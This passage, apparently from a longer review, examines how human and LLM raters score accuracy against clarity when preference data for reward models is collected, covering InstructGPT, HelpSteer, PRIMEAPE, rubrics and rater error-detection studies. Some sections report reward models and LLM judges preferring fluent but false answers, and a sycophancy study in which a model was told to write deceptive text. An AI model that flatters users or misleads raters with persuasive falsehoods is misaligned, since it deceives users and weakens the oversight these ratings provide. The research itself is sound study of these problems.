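OpenAI's change of order creates another problem, because the people who trained the reward model and the people who judged the finished model followed different rules. If InstructGPT had given many answers like B, its designers could not have told whether training had failed or the model had learned to put helpfulness first, as the labelers had during training.

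One defence of the change is that a model that does well under the stricter order has passed a harder test. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons. OpenAI was also exploring ways to make the model sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first during training, particularly by refusing some requests. It worried that models would then refuse innocuous requests too, and that the right degree of caution would vary between applications.

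### InstructGPT's truthfulness results

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, even though its guidelines put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues tested both models on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT invented content in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, although its smallest version scored slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

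OpenAI trained the model on example answers before using preference labels, so the final model's results alone don't show that putting helpfulness first is harmless, or even good for accuracy. OpenAI published separate results for the model at that earlier stage.

| Model | Invented content in closed-domain tasks | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Fine-tuned on example answers only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
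| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

InstructGPT's rate of invented content is slightly lower here than the 21% in the paper, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. The example answers alone had already cut the rate to 7.8%, so the overall fall from GPT-3 can't be credited to the preference labels. The rate then more than doubled after the preference stage. On TruthfulQA, the example answers made little difference, and the score doubled only with the preference stage.

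OpenAI never varied the helpfulness-first order, so its results don't isolate the order's effect. Critics could cite the rise in invented content and supporters could cite TruthfulQA, but other parts of the training changed too. The final stage added the reward model and reinforcement learning, and for the main version of InstructGPT it also mixed in more of the original kind of training text. Any of these could have changed how often the model made things up. To isolate the effect of the order, researchers would have to label the same pairs under both orders, train a separate model on each set of labels with everything else unchanged, and compare the models' errors.

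The closed-domain result is also weak evidence about questions like the London one. A contractor checking a summary can see what the model added by comparing it with the source text on the screen, but one comparing A with B has to know the date of the fire or look it up.

InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying that there was no single answer and listing several, even when the context made one of them fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty, and the reward model had learned to give hedged answers higher scores. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model without the instruction.

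Anthropic's reward models had the opposite fault in a few test cases. In the worst one, a user asked how American presidential elections work. Bai and colleagues report that the models strongly preferred a detailed, well-written explanation with errors, including the wrong number of electors, to a reply that admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. Researchers wrote the flawed explanation, and the reward models had trained only on text from language models, which may explain the preference. The honest reply also contained no information about elections, so the models preferred a flawed explanation to no explanation. That mistake is easier to understand than preferring a fluent but wrong answer to an accurate but unclear one.

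## The case for scoring accuracy and clarity separately

Suppose answer A is accurate but unclear, and answer B is well written but gets a year wrong. A rater who must choose one has to decide how much the error counts against the good prose. With separate scoring, the rater gives each answer a score for accuracy and a score for clarity, and the developer decides how much each counts in a formula that combines them. A might get 5 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, while B gets the reverse. Unlike a single label, these scores show that each answer is better in one respect.

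### The scales in HelpSteer3-Preference

The chip company NVIDIA has published unusually detailed guidelines of this kind, along with a dataset of 40,476 pairs that Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Raters score each answer from 1 to 5 on five axes: correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, verbosity, and overall helpfulness. Complexity and verbosity describe an answer without grading it, so a 5 for verbosity means the answer is long. Correctness and clarity matter most when comparing an accurate but unclear answer with a fluent but wrong one.

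| Score | Correctness and completeness | Coherence and clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely correct, with no necessary detail missing and nothing false or misleading | Clear and consistent throughout |
| 4 | Mostly correct, with a little missing but nothing misleading or invented | Mostly clear, with one or two confusing places |
| 3 | A mix of correct and incorrect information | A little unclear, with run-on sentences, for example |
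| 2 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete | Mostly hard to follow, with some clear parts |
| 1 | Completely wrong | Incomprehensible or irrelevant |

Raters also tick boxes for specific faults. Five boxes cover correctness, including "contains incorrect information", and seven cover clarity, including awkward phrasing, repetition and contradiction.

A deserves a 5 for correctness and a 2 or 3 for clarity, depending on how hard the rater finds it to follow. B gets a 5 for clarity and a 2 or 3 for correctness. Three of its four claims are right, which suggests a 3, but the wrong one is the date the user asked for, which suggests a 2. When raters rank two answers, the guidelines tell them to consider the impact of the errors as well as the number. In the guidelines' example about who won Euro 2024, an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names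 England and gets both right. B should never get a 4, because an answer at that level contains nothing misleading, and a rater who gives it one has either missed the error or excused it.

The two axes overlap more than their names suggest. Correctness includes completeness, so "The Great Fire of London happened in the seventeenth century" would lose points for leaving out the year. This removes the advantage vague answers have under the strict correctness-first rule. Contradictions lower the clarity score, even though an answer that contradicts itself must also contain a false statement.

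In HelpSteer3, the overall helpfulness score covers all the other axes and anything else the rater thinks relevant, with no set weights. Raters following the guidelines then choose the better answer by considering overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, verbosity and complexity. They score accuracy and clarity separately, but they still decide for themselves how much each matters when they judge helpfulness, and that judgement is the main basis for their preference.

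The guidelines don't fully settle how to choose between an accurate but unclear answer and a fluent but wrong one. They tell raters to call an answer "much better" if it is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, but also if there are major differences in readability. If the accurate answer is hard enough to read, each answer counts as much better than the other. The guidelines rank correctness above clarity, but the helpfulness score comes before both, and raters have to decide that score without being given weights.

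When raters explained their preferences in writing, they used words associated with correctness 49.4% of the time and words associated with clarity and coherence 49.5% of the time. These figures count only mentions, and raters can mention clumsy phrasing without letting it decide their preference. The dataset also can't show how raters would treat an unclear but correct medical answer, because the guidelines have them skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

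### Choosing a winner on each criterion

Raters can judge criteria separately without giving scores. To test LLM judges in *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The annotators chose a winner or a tie on each criterion and explained each choice in two or three sentences. The guidelines required them to judge each criterion independently, so they could mark one answer as more truthful, the other as more natural and either one as better overall. Naturalness here means how human-like an answer is, including its flow and tone, so it is closer to polish than to clarity.

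One published example asks for the actor Chris Tucker's first film. One answer gives *House Party 3*, which the annotator confirmed was correct. The other gives *Friday*, then changes it to *Panther*. The annotator rated the two answers equally natural but preferred the correct one for truthfulness and overall quality. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, the contradiction would also have lowered the wrong answer's clarity score. How a guideline defines its criteria can therefore determine whether two answers differ in accuracy alone or in clarity too.

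In 225 of the pairs (10.2%), annotators preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on a different criterion. A single label would have hidden these conflicts. But the count includes every kind of conflict, such as relevance against naturalness, so it does not measure how often accuracy conflicts with writing. Annotators also rejected questions that required specialist knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking, and they marked truthfulness as a tie in 72.4% of pairs. Harder factual questions would probably produce more conflicts over accuracy.

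### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose the developer gives accuracy a weight of $w$ and clarity the remaining weight:

$$S = w \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - w) \times \text{clarity}$$

Suppose answer A scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and answer B scores the reverse. If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity has weight $1 - w$, A's total is $5w + 2(1 - w)$, or $2 + 3w$, and B's is $5 - 3w$. A wins only if accuracy has more than half the weight. At a weight of 40%, B wins by 3.8 to 3.2, and at 60% A wins by the same margin. Whoever chooses $w$ therefore still decides whether accuracy should beat clarity, even when the two are scored separately.

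The result also depends on the rater scoring B's accuracy correctly. If the rater trusts B's confident prose and gives it a 4 for accuracy, B's total rises to $5 - w$, and A wins only if accuracy carries more than three quarters of the weight.

| B's accuracy score | B's total | Weight on accuracy that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 - 3w$ | More than 50% |
| 3 | $5 - 2w$ | More than 60% |
| 4 | $5 - w$ | More than 75% |
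| 5 | 5 | A cannot win |

A rater who misses the error will give B a 5 for accuracy, and no choice of weights can put A ahead. The weights can correct for how much raters care about accuracy, but not for errors they miss.

If accuracy has a high enough weight, the formula becomes the correctness-first rule. On whole-number scales from 1 to 5, one answer can lead another in clarity by at most four points. If accuracy has more than 80% of the weight, a one-point lead in accuracy outweighs a four-point lead in clarity, so clarity matters only between answers with equal accuracy scores. This no longer holds if the developer averages several raters' scores, because one answer can then lead in accuracy by a fraction of a point. Either way, the formula avoids the cycles that a tolerance can create.

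Giving correctness and coherence equal weights does not guarantee that they influence the total score equally. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, scored from 0 to 4, in which the standard deviation was 1.27 for correctness and 0.65 for coherence. Coherence varied less because most of the answers were coherent. With equal weights, a typical difference in correctness would change the total about twice as much as a typical difference in coherence. That might suit a developer who wants accuracy to dominate, but the balance would shift if a new batch of answers varied more in coherence, even with the same weights.

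### Changing the rule without new labels

The strongest argument for separate scoring is that anyone can inspect the weights and change them without collecting new labels. Suppose a developer finds that its chat model makes too many errors. If the developer had trained the model on overall judgements, it would have to rewrite the guidelines and pay raters to compare the answers again. If it had kept separate scores for answers like A and B, it could raise the weight on accuracy from 40% to 60% and retrain on the existing data. It could also use different weights for different products, such as a homework tutor and a tool for historians.

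NVIDIA intended the HelpSteer2 dataset for training and testing reward models with one fixed combination of attributes. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the dataset's existing scores, with minimal changes to the data, to define many different targets and tests how well models can steer towards each one. One set of scores can therefore support several ideas of a good answer, but someone still has to decide which one suits the user.

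The formula could also use an accuracy threshold instead of a weighted sum, and a developer could test several thresholds on the same data before choosing one. If raters gave overall judgements instead, the developer would have to fix the threshold before they started work.

Separate scores also make it easier to find pairs in which accuracy and clarity conflict. An auditor could search for pairs in which raters marked one answer for incorrect information and the other for awkward phrasing, then check which they preferred. Separate scores can also reveal changes in how raters judge answers. In NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. In HelpSteer2, whose guidelines came mainly from the earlier project, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.50. Wang and colleagues think that accuracy became more decisive once nearly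 every answer was coherent. Correlations don't measure how much weight raters gave each quality, but a single overall label would have hidden the shift.

### Ratings compared with preferences

Separate scores would help little if reward models learned poorly from ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and answers. Raters scored each answer on the five axes, then chose between the two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred the winner.

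A model trained on ratings is trained to reduce the squared difference between its predicted score and the raters' score. A model trained on preferences uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between the model's scores for two answers. The researchers trained both kinds of model from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with an intended winner for each.

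| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five axes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of overall helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with stronger ones counting for more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences with their strength | 93.7 |

Ratings and preferences worked about equally well, as long as training used the strength of the preferences. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than making full use of what raters record. Combining the two formats worked best, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

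This result is mixed evidence for separate scoring. Of the two models trained only on ratings, the one trained on a single rating of overall helpfulness scored slightly higher than the one trained on all five axes. The researchers pointed out that a model predicting one rating has no conflicting objectives and needs no weights to combine several. However, the five-axis model scored higher on Chat-Hard, the part of the test that compares good answers with great ones, by 85.5 to 84.2. These differences are small, and the experiment did not specifically test conflict pairs.

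The test is also outdated. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues themselves dismissed RewardBench as no longer relevant for the best reward models. Top models were scoring above 95%, and in some of the mathematics questions they could identify the winning answer by its formatting. A new comparison of ratings and preferences would need a harder test.

Ratings can miss small differences. When two HelpSteer2 answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. C and D could both get 5s for accuracy and clarity, so the formula would treat them as equal even if most readers liked the sentence better than the list. In early experiments, preferences inferred from differences between ratings also made poorer training data than preferences raters gave directly.

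The advantage of ratings is that each one can be interpreted on its own. Two excellent answers should both score near the top of the scale and two dreadful ones near the bottom, whereas the gap between two rewards doesn't show whether the answers are good or bad. On RewardBench, rewards from the best model that the researchers trained on preferences ran from −33.5 to about 2.7, and such a reward is hard to interpret without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. With ratings, a developer can discard every answer below a certain standard.

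### Separate scores from an LLM judge

A language model can also score answers on separate scales. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 score about 256,000 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not on clarity. GPT-4 also gave each answer an overall score in a separate written critique, so the researchers could compare the separate scores with the overall one.

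The reward is the average of the four separate scores, so each has a weight of 25%. An answer that scores 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else therefore averages 4, the same as an answer that scores 4 throughout. This means high scores for the other three qualities can make up for an answer being largely false.

The researchers trained one reward model on the averaged scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same human preference data to both. Across four sets of human comparisons, the model trained on averaged scores predicted 71.0% of preferences correctly, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on overall scores. Most of the difference came from WebGPT, a set of answers to questions that a model researched on the web, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%.

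Cui and colleagues suggested that separate criteria give a more precise assessment, but also that seeing answers together may have made GPT-4's standards more consistent. GPT-4 saw four answers side by side when it scored the separate criteria and only one at a time when it gave the overall score. Because the experiment changed both the criteria and the number of answers shown, it does not show that separating the criteria caused the improvement. It also used judges and reward models from 2023, and newer ones could respond differently.

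### Scoring errors instead of whole answers

A score for accuracy still doesn't identify the mistake. If B gets a 2, the score alone doesn't show the reward model that the error is "1665" and not the bakery. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) addresses this by collecting feedback on particular errors and training a separate reward model for each type. It bases its case partly on earlier research in which people had trouble comparing the overall quality of texts that contained several kinds of error. Marking the location and type of each error gives the developer more information, especially for a long answer, where one reward for the whole text provides little guidance.

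Translation assessors have an older system of this sort, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which they mark each error in a translation and give it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. A formula then converts these into a score. Suppose it deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. A translation with a wrong year would lose five points, and so would an accurate one with five slightly awkward phrases. With a sixth awkward phrase, the accurate translation would score lower than the one with the wrong year. As with A and B, the result depends on the weights, but a reader can see which errors produced it and dispute how many points should be deducted for each.

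Assessors can also check a translation against the original text, an advantage that a rater looking at B lacks.

### A different set of criteria for each prompt

Fixed weights apply the same priorities to every request, although a poem and a question about a date need different ones. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. A rubric for the London question might give eight points for the right year and two for a clear sentence. A judge checks each criterion and adds up the points, so B would get only two out of ten, however good its prose. For a summary aimed at seven-year-olds, simple language could earn most of the points.

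Writing a rubric for every prompt is a lot of work, so some reward-modelling methods have a language model do it. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that using these rubrics can be worse than using none. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the small model Qwen3-8B picked the right answer 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% of the time with rubrics it had generated. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%, and its score on the original RewardBench fell from 89.7% to 88.0%.

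Yue and colleagues sampled Qwen3-8B's failures and had another language model classify them. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2%, and criteria that were rigid or did not fit the answers accounted for another 24.1%. They think the main cause is that the model writes the rubric before it sees any answers. A rubric for the London question might, for example, award points for mentioning Pudding Lane, which would help B even though that detail doesn't help answer the user's question. Their criticism concerns rubrics that a model generates for each prompt, and they accept that rubrics written by people can improve specialist benchmarks.

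They also found lists of criteria too limited, because judges usually apply each item separately and without conditions. A weighted sum has the same limitation, since it can make clarity less important than accuracy but can't make clarity count only when the year is right. The researchers instead had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write one reusable set of instructions for each subject area, covering the order of checks and when to put facts first. This raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.5%. Some of the improvement may come from the 100 examples with known winners that the researchers used in each area to generate and select the instructions. Still, the successful instructions look more like a written guideline with priorities than a table of weights.

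### The cost of separate scores

Scoring accuracy and clarity separately takes time. PRIMEAPE's annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and earned about $25 an hour, so each judgement cost around $5 before any review. At that rate, having three raters judge each of the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference would cost about $607,000. This figure is only illustrative, because the projects used different workers and tasks. PRIMEAPE's annotators also wrote about 150 words of explanation per pair, and giving only scores would be quicker.

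More raters do not guarantee usable scores on every axis. HelpSteer2 used an average of 3.4 annotators per answer and discarded about half of the annotations. Even after that, weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more heavily, was 0.79 for correctness and only 0.43 for coherence. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because kappa can be low when nearly every answer gets a high score. But a developer who gives clarity half the weight would base half the total score on the scale where raters agreed much less.

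Asking an LLM judge about one criterion at a time does not seem to solve the problem. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, on all five criteria together and then on each criterion in a separate request. On average, the judges matched human choices about equally well either way. When the judges also had to explain their choices, separate requests lowered their macro-F1 by 3.0 points. Macro-F1 is a score that gives equal weight to each of the three possible labels. Five requests per pair also cost more than one.

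Scoring accuracy and clarity in separate boxes does not guarantee separate judgements, because a rater's opinion of the prose may affect the accuracy score. The HelpSteer2 correlations cannot rule this out. The correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness could arise because raters cared a great deal about accuracy, or because they formed a general impression and scored both scales to match. If A's clumsy sentence lowers its accuracy score to 4 and B's prose raises its score to 4, the two tie on accuracy and B wins whenever clarity has any weight.

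A developer could have a historian score accuracy and an ordinary reader score clarity. The reader's enjoyment of B would then not directly affect its accuracy score. But the developer would have to pay two people for each pair, and B's fluency could still influence the historian, who has to read its account of the fire to check the date.

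## Can raters tell that the polished answer is wrong?

Even if a guideline requires raters to put accuracy first, a rater who doesn't notice the wrong year in answer B's account of the Great Fire of London will think A and B are equally accurate. That rater will choose B for its writing without breaking the rule.

Suppose a share $q$ of raters notice the error. Under a strict correctness-first rule, these raters choose A and the rest choose B, so A wins a share $q$ of the comparisons. Under the overall-usefulness rule, a share $f$ of those who notice will forgive the error and choose B, so A wins only $q(1-f)$.

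| Raters who notice the error | A wins under correctness-first | A wins if half of those who notice forgive the error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% |

When few raters notice errors, B wins easily under either rule. The choice of rule makes a large difference only when most raters can tell that B is wrong.

The error in the London pair is fairly easy to catch because A and B give different years. An attentive rater can see that at least one of them must be wrong and look up the date. If B had the right year but put the bakery in the wrong street, nothing in A would prompt the rater to check the street.

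### How many errors raters catch

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared how often they and crowdworkers found errors. The crowdworkers checked 1,500 answers from five language models, which had summarised news articles, written product descriptions and answered "how to" questions. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of them. Excluding refusals, the crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of the answers to ordinary prompts, while the researchers found them in 20.3%.

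The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. A typical rater therefore spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look anything up.

The researchers' method of pooling marks may also make individual crowdworkers look less accurate than they were. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, they collected four raters' marks for each answer and used the majority view, or the average if the raters were evenly split. This method drops any error that only one rater noticed. If each rater independently caught 30% of the errors and never raised a false alarm, the pooled marks would show about 22% of the errors, close to the ratio of 4.3 to 20.3. Each rater would still have missed about 70%.

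Programmers did better in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), but they still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Twelve participants, mostly students, compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers people had written on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. They had to rate each answer's correctness before choosing the one they preferred, and they could skip unfamiliar topics. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

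Seven of the twelve participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and readable, comprehensive answers had made them believe something false. On average, participants rated the human answers as more correct, by 4.41 to 3.21 out of 5, and preferred them 65% of the time. Ten named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. But when they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so the figure would have been about 63% if participants had judged every question equally often and correctness hadn't affected when they chose ChatGPT. There is no sign that they preferred ChatGPT's answers mainly when those answers were right. With only 56 pairs of ratings, though, the gap between 63% and 77% could easily be due to chance.

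### Confident answers

In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested whether an assertive tone makes errors harder to spot. They added hidden instructions to the models' prompts, asking for answers that were either cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple, or complex. A separate group of raters confirmed that the answers differed in tone as intended.

| Style requested | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
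|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The same happened with inconsistency, which means misrepresenting information in the prompt. The crowdworkers reported an inconsistency rate of 2.6% for assertive answers, and the researchers reported 19.3%.

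The researchers' figures are rough. If they divided their 300 answers evenly among the five styles, each figure is based on about 60 answers, and 24.6% is only around 14 of them. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the styles differed in more than tone. Still, as the tone became more assertive, the crowdworkers' figures fell while the researchers' rose. Complex language had much less effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

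Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave raters a harder test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "sound can travel through a vacuum" to "the keto diet was developed for weight loss". For each one, a model wrote a paragraph correcting the mistake and another arguing for it. For the second paragraph, they told the model to deceive the reader, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model (also called a reward model) scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair, which gave 1,330 judgements. The crowdworkers could not check facts, and their only instruction about how to choose was to say which answer was better.

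The crowdworkers tended to prefer the truthful paragraph, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that the chat model Claude 2 assigned to each false claim being true. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the truthful paragraph higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false one higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer was only a short denial such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model scored the persuasive false answer higher 95% of the time.

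This is close to a worst case, because few real answers come from 4,096 attempts at deception. A language model wrote both paragraphs, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the true answer is clumsy. The researchers also warned that a few of the "misconceptions" might be true, in which case some raters were right to prefer them.

### Clumsy but right, or fluent but wrong

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came closest to testing a pair like A and B. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. Some answers were accurate but full of grammatical mistakes, as if an intermediate learner of English had written them. Others were fluent but contained several major errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. Wu and Aji edited by hand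 the answers that did not follow their instructions.

The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 better-educated raters whom Wu and Aji call experts, and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one kind of answer has a rating $d$ points above another, its expected score against it is

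$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. The table applies it to answers of about 100 words.

| Judges | Rating of accurate, ungrammatical answers | Rating of fluent answers with several major errors | Expected score of the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 1015 | 1025 | 49% |
| Experts | 1108 | 892 | 78% |
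| GPT-4 | 771 | 861 | 37% |
| Claude-1 | 904 | 979 | 39% |

The two language models preferred the fluent but wrong answers, the experts preferred the accurate ones, and the crowdworkers hardly distinguished between them. The experts judged only 200 pairs across all 12 kinds of answer, so their 78% is estimated from the ratings rather than counted from direct choices between the two kinds.

The crowdworkers didn't distinguish much between any of the answers. Even the fully correct ones had an expected score of only 59% against fluent ones with several major errors. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08. That looks more like careless reading than a decision to value good English as much as the truth, although each crowdworker had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

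The experts had trouble with small errors too. Wu and Aji counted made-up names and incorrect numbers as minor errors, so B's wrong year would probably have been one. Fully correct answers had an expected score of only 54% against answers of the same length and fluency with one minor error. Since the writing was equally fluent, the experts must often have missed the error or thought it didn't matter. Fluent answers with one minor error were slight favourites against accurate but ungrammatical ones. That doesn't settle how the experts would have judged A and B, because B gets wrong the one thing the user asked for.

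### How much errors lower overall scores

A rater can also notice an error and still give the answer a high score. Hosking and colleagues looked at how different errors affected overall scores in their earlier experiment, which used 900 outputs from four language models and from the datasets' own reference answers. One group of crowdworkers checked the outputs for ten types of error:

- harmful content
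- poor fluency
- exceeding a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong formatting
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency with the request
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. With quality checks, the two groups produced 4,440 annotations.

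A Lasso regression then predicted the overall scores from the errors, giving each type of error a weight and reducing weak weights to zero. Six of the ten types kept some weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller effects. The other four types were also the rarest, each occurring in less than 1% of outputs, so their zero weights don't show that raters would tolerate harmful content.

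It also doesn't show that raters knowingly forgave factual errors. The people who gave the overall scores had no instructions to check facts and may not have noticed the errors. The record of which outputs contained errors also came from crowdworkers. If they missed as many errors as in the later experiment, the regression treated many false answers as accurate, which would make factual errors seem less important than they were. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on Gwet's AC1), as one would expect, since refusals are obvious and errors take work to find.

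In the later experiment, assertiveness correlated more strongly with overall scores (0.68) than complexity did (0.53). The researchers could not tell whether raters liked answers because they were assertive or thought good answers sounded more assertive. Answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, were also more assertive than other models' answers with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that RLHF may increase assertiveness more than quality. The finding is tentative because the models also differed in ways other than RLHF.

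The study's overall scores came from crowdworkers using their own criteria, so the results can't show how trained raters would apply a correctness-first rule. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may make different kinds of mistakes.

### When one judgement affects another

Hosking and colleagues' first experiment offers some evidence that a rater's opinion of one quality affects the score for another. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge factuality regardless of the request, so an accurate recipe shouldn't be marked as false even if the prompt asked how to repair a bicycle. Raters correctly marked the mismatched answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspected that a poor first impression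 had affected how raters judged everything else.

Wu and Aji's data contain a similar pattern, although they don't discuss it. In a second round, judges compared the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The answers with major factual errors were fluent, but the experts rated their language at 1010, closer to the 992 for the ungrammatical answers than to the 1109 for the correct ones. GPT-4 rated the language of the answers with major errors 420 points below that of the correct answers. Some of this gap may be legitimate, because the language category included coherence and tone, and a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day could seem incoherent. Still, a score for clarity may partly reflect the judge's opinion of the facts.

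The mismatched answers tested only the effect of irrelevance. But the assertiveness experiment suggests that presentation can also affect judgements of fact, so good prose could raise B's accuracy score.

The order of the questions may matter too. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error than the scores of people who had not checked. The researchers called this priming, and it suggests that asking about accuracy first might make accuracy count for more in the final preference. But raters who disliked an answer may have marked it down on both questions, which could also explain the stronger correlation.

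### Evidence from newer models

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features. They found that raters were somewhat more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, but also somewhat more likely to choose a truthful one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined part of their case using three datasets, including Anthropic's, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied. The largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Raters who choose an agreeable answer have therefore not necessarily missed an error, though the analysis did not measure how often raters miss errors.

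Other recent studies have tested language models as judges. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) varied the writing style of scientific ideas while keeping the substance the same, and found that style swayed LLM judges. Mikhailov and colleagues compared 12 LLM judges with human raters on truthfulness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a macro-F1 score of 53.2 out of 100, while a judge that always declared a tie would have scored 27.8. These scores measure agreement with the human raters, so a judge that caught an error the raters missed would have lost points.

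The detection rates from 2023 may not apply to current models. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes produces fewer pairs like A and B. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to find, and a rater who has seen 50 accurate answers in a row may stop checking. These changes have opposite effects, so the 2023 rates could be too high or too low.

### Better raters and more of them

Wu and Aji's comparison is the best evidence that choosing different raters helps. With the same instructions, the expected score of an accurate but ungrammatical answer against a fluent one with major errors rose from 49% with crowdworkers to 78% with experts. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions. They may have done better because they read more carefully.

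Knowing the subject ought to help raters spot errors too, but the evidence is weaker. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing an error, although half of their participants blamed a lack of expertise. With twelve people, the study could easily have missed an effect. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for coding ones. Agreement between raters was almost the same on those questions as on general ones, with a weighted kappa of about 0.89 or 0.90 for each. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because raters who miss the same error also agree.

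Hosking and colleagues recommended using either trained and incentivised raters or several raters whose judgements are carefully aggregated, but they tested neither approach. Aggregation can make error detection worse. If raters notice errors independently, the result depends heavily on how the developer combines their judgements.

| Share of raters who notice an error | Chance that most of five notice | Chance that at least one of five notices |
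|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |

A majority vote helps if most raters would notice the error, but when few would, the others usually outvote the person who did. HelpSteer3-Preference has a related weakness, because Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair and kept the three that agreed most. If four raters preferred B and one preferred A because of the year, the filter would discard the judgement of the rater who had found the mistake. The developer could instead have someone look up any claim that even one rater flags. That would catch more errors but also mean checking false alarms, and none of these studies tried it.

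### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji also had judges compare answers on accuracy alone, and GPT-4 improved a great deal. When it made one overall choice, accurate but ungrammatical answers had an expected score of 37% against fluent ones with major errors. That score rose to 78% when GPT-4 compared only accuracy.

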